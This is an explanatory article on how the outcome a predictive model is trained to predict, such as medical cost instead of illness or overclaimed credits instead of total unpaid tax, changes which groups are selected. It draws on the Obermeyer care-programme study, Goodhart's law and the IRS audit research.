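# Success Metrics as Proxies: How the Choice of What a Model Predicts Changes Who Is Favoured

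## From a goal to a number: what a success metric stands in for

A success metric is a number an organisation uses to train a predictive model, choose between candidate models, or judge a model in use. A predictive model is a procedure that finds patterns in past records and uses them to estimate something still unknown about a person, such as next year's illness or the chance of repaying a loan. Employers use such estimates to shortlist applicants, banks to grant credit, courts to weigh whether to detain a defendant before trial, and hospitals to decide which patients get extra attention. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) cites industry estimates that one commercial type of risk-prediction tool covers roughly 200 million people a year in American health care.

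An organisation's goal is what it wants a decision to achieve, such as helping the sickest patients or hiring people who will do the job well. Databases rarely contain a direct measure of the goal, so the developer picks a recorded outcome for the model to predict, which practitioners call the target or the label. The target is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Two reasonable proxies can rank the same people differently, and when places are scarce, the ranking determines who gets one. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, concluded that whether a model violates a given notion of fairness often depends on what it predicts.

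### Choosing patients for a care programme

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for patients with complex illnesses. These programmes provide dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments, which makes them expensive, so places are rationed. The goal is to give places to the patients who will benefit most, where benefit is the difference between how a patient fares with the programme and how the same patient would have fared without it. Only one of those outcomes can be observed for any patient. Health systems therefore assume, as Obermeyer and colleagues explain, that the patients with the greatest care needs will benefit most. Using need as a proxy for benefit turns a causal question into a prediction problem.

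The data has no column for need either. Insurance claims record what each patient's care cost, and sick people generate bills, so many developers train their models with a patient's total medical spending over the coming year as the target. The people who use the resulting score may not know this. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health organisations, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) imagine an employee who asks a colleague which variable the team's "risk engine" predicts. The colleague, a little confused, answers that it predicts risk. Only the developer's promotional materials reveal that the variable is cost.

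Every model makes errors, and the developer has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose two patients go on to cost $5,000 and $60,000. Model P predicts $7,000 and $50,000; model Q predicts $12,000 and $54,000. If the developer adds up the errors, P wins, with a total of $12,000 against $13,000. If the developer squares each error before adding, which is a common rule in statistics, Q wins, because squaring makes P's single error of $10,000 count for more than Q's errors of $7,000 and $6,000 combined. Neither rule takes health into account, but a developer who squares the errors has decided, perhaps implicitly, that large errors matter most. In spending data, those tend to fall on the most expensive patients.

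Developers usually build several models and keep the one that does best on records they held back from training. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) lists accuracy, the rates of true and false positives, and the area under the receiver operating curve (AUC) as common measures for this comparison. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who has the outcome above a randomly chosen person who does not. In the care programme, the outcome might be "among the costliest tenth of patients". A single figure covers everyone, so it can hide poor performance in a subgroup. It also cannot reveal a badly chosen target, since the held-back records carry the same label as the training records. As Passi and Barocas point out, the figure then reflects how well the model predicts the label, whatever the true outcome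 was, so a high AUC for cost is evidence only that the model predicts cost well.

To turn a score into a decision, the organisation needs a cut-off. The health system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the programme would help. Out of 1,000 patients, 30 qualify on the score alone, 420 depend on a doctor's judgement and 550 get no referral by this route. A percentile ranks patients against each other but doesn't measure how ill they are, so the top cut-off would still select 3% of patients if all of them became sicker.

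Managers further up may see only the number of patients enrolled, or average spending per enrolled patient compared with the year before. A health system that carries the financial risk of its patients' care has good reason to watch spending, but spending can fall even if the programme does nothing, because patients with unusually high bills one year tend to have lower bills the next. The programme began with the question of whom it would help, but the managers' figure measures spending. Each replacement along the way had a sensible reason and was easier to measure than what it replaced.

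The same substitution can happen in hiring. An employer may want personable sales staff, but Passi and Barocas observe that this quality is hard to specify and even harder to measure, while sales figures are easy to monitor. The employer may therefore define a "good" applicant as the one with the highest predicted sales.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) formalises the structure these systems share. The target is Y, which nobody knows when the decision is made. The model computes a prediction Ŷ = f(X) from a person's recorded characteristics X. The simplest decision rule sets D = 1 (select) if Ŷ exceeds a threshold τ, and D = 0 otherwise. This notation has no symbol for the goal that Y stands in for. If a care programme used cost as Y, a perfect predictor (Ŷ = Y for everybody) would lead it to enrol exactly the costliest patients, who might not be the ones it would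 help most.

### Favourable decisions

A favourable decision is the outcome that the person concerned would prefer. In the care programme, that means being selected. In the system that Austria's public employment service used to rate job seekers, it means a high score. Baumann recounts that low scores reduced access to support programmes. In fraud detection, by contrast, people prefer not to be selected. The Dutch algorithm that looked for fraud in childcare benefits led to wrongful accusations and ruinous financial consequences for families.

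The same kind of measurement error can hurt people in one system and spare them in another. A target that understates a group's need, as cost does for patients who struggle to get to a doctor, keeps those people out of a care programme. In a system that picks people for investigation, a target that was too low for a group would shield its members, and the harm comes from one that is too high. Arrests are the usual example. Suresh and Guttag explain that minority communities often have more police attention and higher arrest rates, so the same amount of crime leads to different numbers of arrests in different communities.

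The two kinds of mistake also harm different people. A false positive is someone the model wrongly marks as having the outcome, and a false negative is someone it wrongly passes over. Suresh and Guttag suggest that in predictive policing, the police may care most about false negatives, because they do not want to miss high-risk people, while the communities being watched may care most about false positives. In the care programme, a false positive gets a nurse they did not much need, which harms the next patient in the queue.

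### Selection rate and calibration

The selection rate of a group is the share of its members whom the model's ranking or cut-off selects. A score is calibrated across groups for a given outcome if people with the same score have the same average outcome, regardless of group. Obermeyer and colleagues write this condition for White and Black patients as E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B], where R is the score, E is the average, and Y is the outcome being checked. In their analysis Y can be cost or health, so calling a score "calibrated" means very little unless the outcome is specified.

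An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. A clinic has 100 patients in each of two groups, A and B. Its model scores each patient's predicted cost as high or low, and everyone with a high score gets a place in the programme.

| Group and score | Patients | Average cost next year | Average number of chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, high | 20 | $10,000 | 4 |
| A, low | 80 | $2,000 | 1 |
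| B, high | 10 | $10,000 | 5 |
| B, low | 90 | $2,000 | 1.5 |

The selection rate is 20% in group A and 10% in group B. The score is calibrated for cost, because a high score corresponds to $10,000 in both groups and a low score to $2,000. It is not calibrated for health, because patients in group B have more chronic conditions than patients in group A with the same score. Overall, patients in group B average 1.85 conditions against 1.6 in group A, yet they are selected half as often. This happens because the clinic spends less on each condition in group B ($2,000 against $2,500 among high scorers), so a patient there has to be sicker to reach the same cost.

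Unequal selection rates alone would not have shown whether anything was wrong. If group A had contained twice as many very sick patients, the goal would have required a split of 20 places to 10. But an auditor who tested calibration for cost would have found nothing wrong. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* makes the same point about real cost-prediction models, which predicted cost accurately for both Black and White patients even though patients with equal scores had very different needs. Researchers have proposed several other fairness criteria, and not all of them can hold at once. Obermeyer and colleagues chose calibration because it was the most relevant to how the health system used the score.

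### Goodhart's law and what it leaves out

People who worry about metrics often cite Goodhart's law. In the early 1970s central banks began to guide policy by measures of the money supply, and each country tended to choose the measure whose relationship with national income had been steadiest. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He later described the remark, in the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), as a humorous throwaway line based on limited empirical observation.

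The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audit in British universities, *'Improving ratings'*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern's "target" is a figure that somebody has to reach, not the target that a model predicts.

Both sentences are loose enough to cover several mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse, and they distinguish four variants:

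- Regressional: choosing the top scorers on an imperfect proxy also chooses those whom chance or irrelevant factors have pushed up, as a basketball team would discover if it drafted players on height alone.
- Extremal: a relationship that held for ordinary values fails at extreme ones, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limits.
- Causal: someone acts on the proxy in a way that breaks its link with the goal, as when a teacher raises the recorded grades and no pupil has learned anything more.
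- Adversarial: people with aims of their own respond to the metric, as in the (possibly legendary) story of colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras.

The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), which treats the regressional variant as the easiest to correct, since a statistician who knows how noisy the proxy is can discount high values. In the simplest model, the metric is M = G + noise, where G is the goal. If G and the noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, people who score four points above average on M are, on average, only two points above average on G. A higher M still predicts a higher G, but this can fail when the noise has a different distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and finds only a weak effect for normally distributed noise. When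 extreme errors are common enough that the noise has a thicker power-law tail than the goal, M and G become negatively correlated among the top values of M, and selecting harder does harm.

The online essay *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to counting the regressional variant as part of Goodhart's law. It argues that the variant does not feel like anything the original law was about, and that any natural definition that included it would be very broad. The objection has some force, because the noise was there before anybody selected on the metric.

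The clinic example falls even more clearly outside Goodhart's law, which covers only part of what can go wrong with a success metric. Some proxies fail before anyone optimises or games them. In the clinic's oldest records, cost already understated need in group B. Nobody had changed their behaviour in response to the model, and the relationship between cost and need did not collapse. The gap lowers group B's figures year after year, unlike the noise in the equation above, which affects everyone alike. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) study the opposite situation, where the training data are clean and the trouble starts only when people who know the model alter their own data, at some expense to themselves, to get a better prediction.

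A model trained to predict a faulty target does not improve with more data of the same kind. Suresh and Guttag imagine two engineers. One finds that a smile detector misses too many women's smiles, collects more pictures of women, and sees the errors fall. The other trains a model to predict which job candidates are suitable, using people's ratings of past candidates, and finds that it seldom picks women. Collecting more examples of women changes nothing in this case, because the new examples come with the same sort of ratings.

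## When the target measures one group differently from another

Label bias is a systematic gap between a target and the quantity it stands in for. It changes who gets selected when the gap is larger for one group than for another. The hiring model that seldom picked women fits this pattern if the people who rated past candidates marked women down.

Random errors in a target do less damage. If clerks mistype hospital bills, some will be too high and others too low, and the mistakes will roughly cancel over thousands of patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* suggests that researchers have paid less attention to label bias because they often assume that errors in proxies are harmless in this way. Its counterexample is the use of arrests to measure offending. Diagnosis can also be a biased proxy. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities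 in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) considers a model of diabetes risk whose data record who has been diagnosed rather than who has the disease. If undiagnosed diabetes is more common in some groups, the model can underpredict their risk, and they may go without care.

### Why better prediction does not close the gap

Let N be a person's need, expressed in the same units as the target Y. In group A the target is correct, so Y = N. In group B it is too low by a fixed amount d, so Y = N − d. Suppose the organisation's model predicts the target perfectly, so that its score R equals Y for everybody. A person in group A with a score of r then has a need of r, while a person in group B with the same score has a need of r + d, because r = N − d.

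Real models make errors, but the result holds for them too, as long as the score is calibrated for the target in both groups. People with a score of r then have an average Y of r whichever group they belong to, and their average need is:

E[N | R = r, A] = r

E[N | R = r, B] = r + d

Neither line includes the size of the model's errors, so halving those errors will make the ranking by Y more accurate but leave the difference in need at each score at d.

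With a perfect model and a cut-off at τ, people in group A get a place if their need exceeds τ, but people in group B get one only if their need exceeds τ + d. How much this lowers group B's selection rate depends on where the cut-off lies. Suppose need follows the same bell curve in both groups and d is 0.3 standard deviations. A cut-off that selects 3% of group A then selects about 1.5% of group B, which is half the rate. A looser cut-off that selects 45% of group A selects about a third of group B, which is lower by about a quarter.

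The shortfall can vary. If the target records only a fraction k of group B's need, so that Y = kN, a score of r in group B corresponds to a need of r/k, and the gap widens as people get sicker. The high scorers in the invented clinic had this kind of gap, with k = 0.8 ($2,000 per condition in group B against $2,500 in group A).

A model that predicts cost less accurately can be fairer. If a model's only input is a correct measure of how ill each patient is, it gives equally ill patients equal scores, so its cost predictions are too high for group B and too low for group A. If the developer adds last year's spending, the model can learn that some patients spend less than others who are just as ill. Its cost predictions improve, but patients in group B drop down the ranking. This can happen even when group membership is not an input, because past spending correlates with it.

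Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that this mechanism differs from other kinds of algorithmic bias and is harder to detect. A is the recorded quantity, such as cost, and B is the one the organisation cares about, such as health. An auditor who compares predictions with A may find them accurate for each group. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) warns that an algorithm can satisfy group fairness criteria while predicting the wrong quantity, and proposes a separate test for this problem.

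### Patients with equal scores and unequal health

Obermeyer and colleagues could look for this gap directly because they had the algorithm's inputs, its target, its scores and the patients' later health. Researchers outside a company rarely get all four. The study covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015 whose care fell under contracts that put the health system at financial risk. Of these, 6,079 identified themselves as Black and 43,539 as White. All were insured. The algorithm used age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs from the previous year's insurance claims, but not race.

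In a talk about the study, Mullainathan (2021) said that patients with the same score should have the same needs, because the health system treats them alike. But at the 97th percentile, where the system automatically identified patients for the care programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Obermeyer and colleagues used results from earlier trials and long-term studies to calculate that the difference in blood pressure alone implied a 7.6% difference in mortality, and the difference in blood sugar control implied a 30% difference.

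The same scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care in the following year cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

Black patients cost more on average than White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, but they were also sicker, with an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions against 1.20. Because they had 58% more conditions and only 12% more spending, comparing average costs alone could have given the false impression that cost favoured them. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the shortfall was $1,144, so differences in which conditions people had account for a little over a third of the larger figure. These two shortfalls correspond to d in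 the derivation.

Black patients also had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues mention obstacles to seeing a doctor that insurance does not remove, including distance, transport, work and childcare, all of which affect poor patients more. They also point to the relationship between patients and doctors. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up noticeably more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. The hospital's data cannot separate these causes, but each of them lowers a patient's recorded cost without making the patient healthier.

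To express the gap in terms of places, the researchers simulated swapping healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase, which is the study's most quoted result, measures how large the gap was at the cut-off. It is not a forecast of what a better algorithm would do, because the swaps relied on patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which no model could know in advance. The swaps also ran only from White patients to Black patients. The same team ran a separate experiment to measure the effect of a different target.

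### Three targets for the same patients

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on a random two-thirds of their data, without race as an input. The models differed only in their target. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. Using the remaining third of the data, the researchers examined who was in the top 3% of each model's ranking and how much of each outcome those patients accounted for.

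| Target | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, but none did badly on the others. The racial make-up of the top group varied far more between models than performance did. The Black share nearly doubled from the first model to the third, while the share of total costs captured fell by 4.4 percentage points.

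A health system trying to save money would give up few avoidable costs by choosing patients for their chronic conditions instead of their total cost. Patients chosen for chronic conditions accounted for 18.2% of avoidable costs, compared with 18.7% for those chosen for total cost. Most of the spending that the chronic-conditions model missed was therefore spending that a care programme was unlikely to prevent. The avoidable-cost model captured more avoidable costs than either of the others and still selected about 50% more Black patients than the total-cost model. All three targets would have seemed reasonable to planners, and a ranking could also combine several targets.

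The 26.7% is also a more realistic guide than the 46.5% to what changing the target could achieve at this hospital, because it comes from a working model that used only the previous year's data.

### What the doctors corrected

The algorithm did not decide enrolment alone. Primary care doctors reviewed patients above the 55th percentile and could correct the ranking if they noticed that some were sicker than their scores suggested.

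The programme enrolled 1.3% of the sample. Obermeyer and colleagues compared those patients with the ones that four simple rules would have chosen for the same number of places.

| How patients are chosen | Black share | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Highest predicted number of conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
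| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Highest predicted number of conditions overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Black patients made up 19.2% of those actually enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a random draw among people with similar scores, a difference that could easily be chance. The increase is less than a tenth of what a ranking by predicted illness would have produced, which would have raised the share to 29.2%. The enrolled patients also had no more chronic conditions than those in the random draw.

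The third row shows how much room there was for correction. It keeps the number of places at each score level the same and changes only who gets them. That would have brought the Black share to 26.9% and nearly doubled the amount of illness among enrolled patients. The doctors' influence on enrolment is hard to isolate, because it also depended on administrative matters such as which practice a patient attended and whether they lived in a nursing home. A doctor's judgement also could not help patients whose understated costs had put them below the 55th percentile, since this route never brought them to the doctor's attention.

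### The manufacturer repeats the analysis

The study did not name the algorithm. KFF Health News, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, identified its maker as Optum, part of the insurance company UnitedHealth Group. Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which then repeated their analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. It found the same problem, with Black patients having 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores.

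The researchers then suggested a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the sample, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Since only the target had changed, it must have been responsible for most of the gap. The manufacturer's result also partly addresses the concern that a single academic hospital might be unusual, although both datasets lacked people without insurance.

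Optum accepted the researchers' numbers but called their conclusion "misleading", according to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, an online collection of reports about harm from AI systems. The company said the cost model was one of many pieces of information used to select patients, the most important being the doctor's expertise. Real enrolment at the hospital gives this defence little support. In a statement quoted in another report in the database, UnitedHealth also thanked the researchers for "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost". The model did predict cost well, which is the condition under which the derivation produces a gap in need.

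### Errors that cancel in the average

Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish patients' records, so they released synthetic data that imitate them. The data cover 48,784 patient-years, each of which is one patient's record for one year. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses these data to find out which patients the score gets wrong.

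The researchers first converted the commercial score into a predicted number of illnesses, using a curve on which a higher score never predicts fewer illnesses. They then sorted patients, without using race or sex, into "pockets" of people whose earlier records were similar on the factors that best predict illness. They learned the pockets from one part of the data and measured the errors in another, which guards against mistaking chance patterns for real ones.

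Across all patients, the converted score predicted an average of 1.35 conditions, and the actual average was 1.36. This agreement is weak evidence of quality because the conversion pulls the two averages together. Of the five main pockets, the one with patients who had high blood pressure and many earlier conditions held a third of all patient-years, and the score predicted 0.78 too few conditions there. In the four healthier pockets, it predicted between 0.19 and 0.72 too many. The largest overprediction was for people with no routine laboratory tests but fairly high earlier costs. The score predicted 0.92 conditions for them, and they had 0.20.

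A second way of sorting the patients picked out the 3% of patient-years with kidney disease and the most earlier conditions. The score predicted 4.3 conditions for this group, but they had 7.7. A care programme would presumably most want to find these people. The analysis measures errors in predicted illness and does not simulate enrolment, so it doesn't show whether their scores were still high enough to get them a place.

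The pockets also separate two reasons why the score understated illness more for Black patients than for White patients, by 0.65 conditions on average:

- Black patients were more often in the pocket where the score was too low for everyone. It held 49% of Black patient-years and 33% of White ones.
- Within that pocket, the score still understated Black patients' illness by 0.61 conditions more than White patients'. Two other pockets had smaller gaps in the same direction.

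The derivation with a constant d describes only the second of these. The first would occur even if cost measured both groups the same way, because a score that pulls everyone towards the average rates very sick people too low, which disadvantages whichever group has more of them.

Modenesi and colleagues also trained two models that differed only in their target. One predicted cost and the other predicted the number of conditions. With the illness target, they detected no gap between Black and White patients in any pocket, though a small overall gap of 0.13 conditions remained. Less expectedly, the cost model overstated women's illness by 0.73 conditions more than men's, in every main pocket, while the illness model did not. Pregnancy may be part of the reason, since it is expensive but is not a chronic illness. A target can therefore understate one group's need and overstate another's in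 the same hospital, and someone who checked only race would miss the difference by sex. These results describe the synthetic data, which may differ from the real patients in ways nobody outside the original team can check.

### A count of illnesses is also a proxy

All of these comparisons treat the number of chronic conditions as the better measure of need. A condition counts only if someone has recorded it, which usually requires the patient to see a doctor. If the obstacles that lower Black patients' spending also lead to missed diagnoses, the count understates their need too, and the true difference at the cut-off is larger than 26.3%. The blood tests and blood pressure readings are a partial check, since they measure severity without relying on a diagnosis but exist only for patients who came in for them.

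The count is also crude because it gives arthritis and kidney failure one point each. Two patients with four conditions each may need very different amounts of help, and some very ill patients may not benefit from a nurse and extra appointments. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health has many dimensions and no single precise measure. An audit can only be as good as the outcome it uses as a reference, and Modenesi and colleagues note that their audit worked because the data happened to contain a better-aligned outcome than cost.

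The count, the laboratory results and the blood pressure readings all show Black patients in worse health at the same score. These measures are imperfect for partly different reasons, so the direction of the finding does not depend on the count alone. The exact size of the gap and the best replacement for cost are less certain.

### The case for cost

Cost has advantages as a target. The care programmes aim partly to reduce spending, and patients who are about to become expensive may offer the most opportunity to do so. Obermeyer says in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that cost is a very efficient summary of someone's health needs and is available in many datasets without cleaning. Spending, unlike a count of illnesses, also gives more weight to conditions that take more treatment.

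Predicting cost was also the industry standard. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms in 2016, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. A manufacturer that chose another target would have looked worse in that comparison, no matter how well its model identified sick patients.

Even for a health system whose main interest is savings, avoidable cost is closer to the goal than total cost. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care programmes reduce costs mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A patient who will have an expensive planned operation next year has a high predicted cost, but a care nurse can do little to reduce it. In the hospital's data, predicting avoidable cost also selected more Black patients than predicting total cost.

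Not every risk model has to show the same bias. Milliman (2020), an actuarial firm, tested two of its own models for Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans. It found no indication of racial bias, using a definition based on the one in the Science study. The firm had a commercial interest in that result, but it is plausible because these models work from diagnoses. A model that does not use past spending as an input has less opportunity to learn that some patients spend less than others who are equally ill.

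### Cost as a target in 2025 and 2026

Cost is still a common target. Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston runs one of the country's oldest care coordination programmes, with more than 4,500 patients. Oreskovic, Allon and Erwin (2025) report in *Care Coordination Engagement Patterns in Long-Term Patients* that an algorithm identifies most of the patients who qualify. It looks for people who have several chronic conditions, use services heavily and are predicted to become expensive. Illness therefore affects selection, but the algorithm predicts cost and use of care. Doctors can also ask for a patient to join.

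The Boston algorithm relies partly on the Adjusted Clinical Group (ACG) System, widely used software from Johns Hopkins University that sorts patients by their diagnoses and use of care. The models published with the software predict costs, hospital stays and readmissions. In *Improving Models to Predict Care Utilization Using Machine Learning*, Kitchen, Zhang and colleagues (June 2026) tested whether newer techniques would improve predictions from the system's data. They predicted which patients would be among the costliest 5% and which would be admitted to hospital. They acknowledge that both targets measure use of care, but consider them informative general indicators of clinical risk.

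In Kitchen and colleagues' study of 350,463 patients, the best machine-learning method predicted high cost with an AUC of 0.891, compared with 0.886 for ordinary logistic regression. This gain is tiny compared with the effect of changing the target in the 2019 experiment, which nearly doubled one group's share of the places. Kitchen and colleagues did not test other targets, and they write that the fairness of these tools still needs assessment. Pregnancy was among the inputs most strongly associated with high cost in their models, which is consistent with the synthetic data, where women's illness was overstated.

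Spending is also still used to judge new products. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), a trade magazine, reported on an AI model that sorts insurance members by risk. Part of the evidence that it did so more accurately than Medicare's own risk model was that its high-risk group cost an average of $31,078 a year, against $22,219 for the Medicare model's. The higher figure shows that the AI model found more expensive people, but not whether they were also sicker, or sicker to the same degree in every group.

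Some critics within the industry still favour choosing patients by cost. *Preventing Tomorrow's High-Cost Claims* (2025), a commentary based on 13.1 million people in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, argues that care programmes should stop concentrating on patients who are already expensive. In 2019, spending on those patients fell by 41.6%, while spending on patients with "rising risk" nearly doubled. Under its recommendation, nurses would go to different people, chosen because their bills are about to grow.

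These examples include a long-running programme and a widely used commercial system, more than five years after the Science study showed that the choice of target can change who is favoured. They are not a survey, so they cannot establish what share of American programmes predict cost.

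## Choosing among several defensible targets

A target can be accurate for every group and still favour one of them, because it covers only part of what the organisation wants. Economists call the parts it leaves out omitted payoffs. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) examines this problem in judges' decisions about whether defendants wait for trial in jail or at home. An algorithm may rank defendants correctly by their risk of missing a court date, but a judge may also care about violent crime and the racial make-up of the jail. The paper concludes that anyone who turns predictions into decisions has to specify which payoffs count.

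Better records would reduce label bias but would not fix an omitted payoff, because in that case the records are already right about what they cover. The organisation has to choose between targets that each capture something it wants, and the choice is often less obvious than it looks. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multi-Target Multiplicity* that even a lender who predicts default must decide how many months of missed payments count as a default.

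### Who gets a tax audit

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, audits about one in 200 individual tax returns. The favourable decision here is not to be audited, because an audited taxpayer has to produce evidence, often while the agency withholds a refund that a poor family may need for rent.

The two main ways to underreport what one owes are to understate taxable income and to claim a tax credit for which one doesn't qualify. Some credits are refundable, which means the government pays out the difference if the credit exceeds the tax bill. The largest is the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low- and middle-income workers and paid up to $6,143 in 2014 to families with three or more children. A dollar of unreported tax and a dollar of overclaimed credit cost the government the same.

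*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examines about 148 million returns for 2014 and the roughly 780,000 ordinary audits that followed. It also uses nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers from 2010 to 2014. Ordinary audits reveal errors only on returns the IRS chose to examine, whereas the random audits show how common each kind of error is among all taxpayers.

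The IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it does not record race. Researchers estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood, and checked the estimates against North Carolina voter records. They then calculated the gap in audit rates using two methods. Under conditions that the voter records supported, one method understates the gap and the other overstates it, so the true gap should lie between the two results.

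The IRS audits EITC claimants of any race more than four times as often as other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. In the breakdown that Elzayn and colleagues prefer, this explains only about a fifth of the racial gap in audit rates, while differences in audit rates between Black and other claimants explain 70% to 73%. Other breakdowns put that second share anywhere from 32% to 83%. Among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others, and a disparity remained when the researchers compared claimants who had underreported similar amounts.

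### Credits or total tax

Software selects most of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) returns that the IRS audits. About three quarters of these audits came from a programme called the Dependent Database, which government documents say is meant to find people who do not qualify for refundable credits. Its target therefore leaves out tax that people avoid by hiding income.

To see how much this mattered, Elzayn and colleagues took the EITC claimants from the random audits, whose true errors they knew, and simulated four selection rules. Each rule ranked the claimants and selected the top 1.45%, the actual audit rate for this group. Two rules targeted overclaimed credits and two targeted total underreported tax. For each target, one rule ranked claimants by a model's predictions from information available before an audit, and the other, an "oracle", ranked them by the true amounts to show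 what a perfect model would do.

| Rule | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Underreported tax found per year | Audit cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $2.3 billion | $13 million |
| Credits, oracle | 2.31% | 1.23% | $4.0 billion | $23 million |
| Total tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $4.1 billion | $134 million |
| Total tax, oracle | 0.74% | 1.63% | $8.9 billion | $99 million |

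The actual rates in 2014 were 3.00% for Black claimants and 1.04% for others, close to the first row. These figures come from the more cautious of two methods; the other gives wider gaps in the same directions. The model selects Black claimants 2.6 times as often as others under the credit target, but about a quarter as often under the total-tax target, where it also finds nearly 80% more underreported tax.

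The two targets select returns with different kinds of error. In the credit oracle's selection, 80% of returns claimed a child or other dependent who did not qualify, compared with 27% in the total-tax oracle's selection. Unreported business income appeared in 27% of the credit oracle's selection and 86% of the total-tax oracle's. The size of a credit limits how much anyone can overclaim, but hidden income has no such limit. Some people with substantial businesses hide so much income that they appear poor enough for the EITC, and they owe the largest sums.

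These people are disproportionately not Black. Black claimants more often make mistakes about dependents, at a rate the cautious method estimates as 26.6%, against 16.3% for other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues think that lower marriage rates contribute, because someone who lives with a partner generally cannot claim the partner's child, even if they help support the child. A model trained on the credit target can identify all of these errors correctly and still direct most of the scrutiny at one group.

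The total-tax target would also treat the groups unequally, because the IRS would audit other claimants nearly four times as often as Black claimants. Someone who wanted equal audit rates would object to both targets. The argument for the total-tax target is that it selects audits by the amount of tax at stake.

### What the switch would cost

The IRS can check cheaply whether a child qualifies by sending a letter and asking for documents. Auditing an EITC return costs about $23 in examiners' time if the return has no substantial business income, and about $370 if it does. Under the predicted rules in the table, returns with substantial business income make up 3% of the audits that target credits and 93% of those that target total tax, which is why the cost rises tenfold.

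Even so, the additional tax found is many times the additional cost. Auditors would find about $1.7 billion more per year, after costs, under the total-tax rule, or about $1.5 billion more if the calculation uses the hours that examiners spent on the much more thorough random audits. Appeals and unpaid bills would reduce the amounts actually collected.

The better target depends on how the agency measures success. Under the credit rule, the agency finds over $170 in tax for each dollar it spends on audits, compared with about $31 under the total-tax rule. A manager who measured tax found per dollar spent would keep the credit target, but one who measured tax found minus costs would replace it.

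The IRS also could not switch to the total-tax rule immediately, because business audits need more experienced examiners. Elzayn and colleagues ran a version that kept the share of business returns at its current level. With this constraint, the total-tax rule selected more Black claimants than it did without it, but still fewer than the credit rule or the actual audits.

### What the prediction model added

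The choice of target accounts for only part of the gap. In practice, the audit rate for Black claimants was 1.96 percentage points higher than for other claimants. The credit oracle, which makes no prediction errors, produced a gap of 1.08 points. The researchers' prediction model, with the same target, produced a gap of 1.75 points, so prediction errors made the gap about 60% larger.

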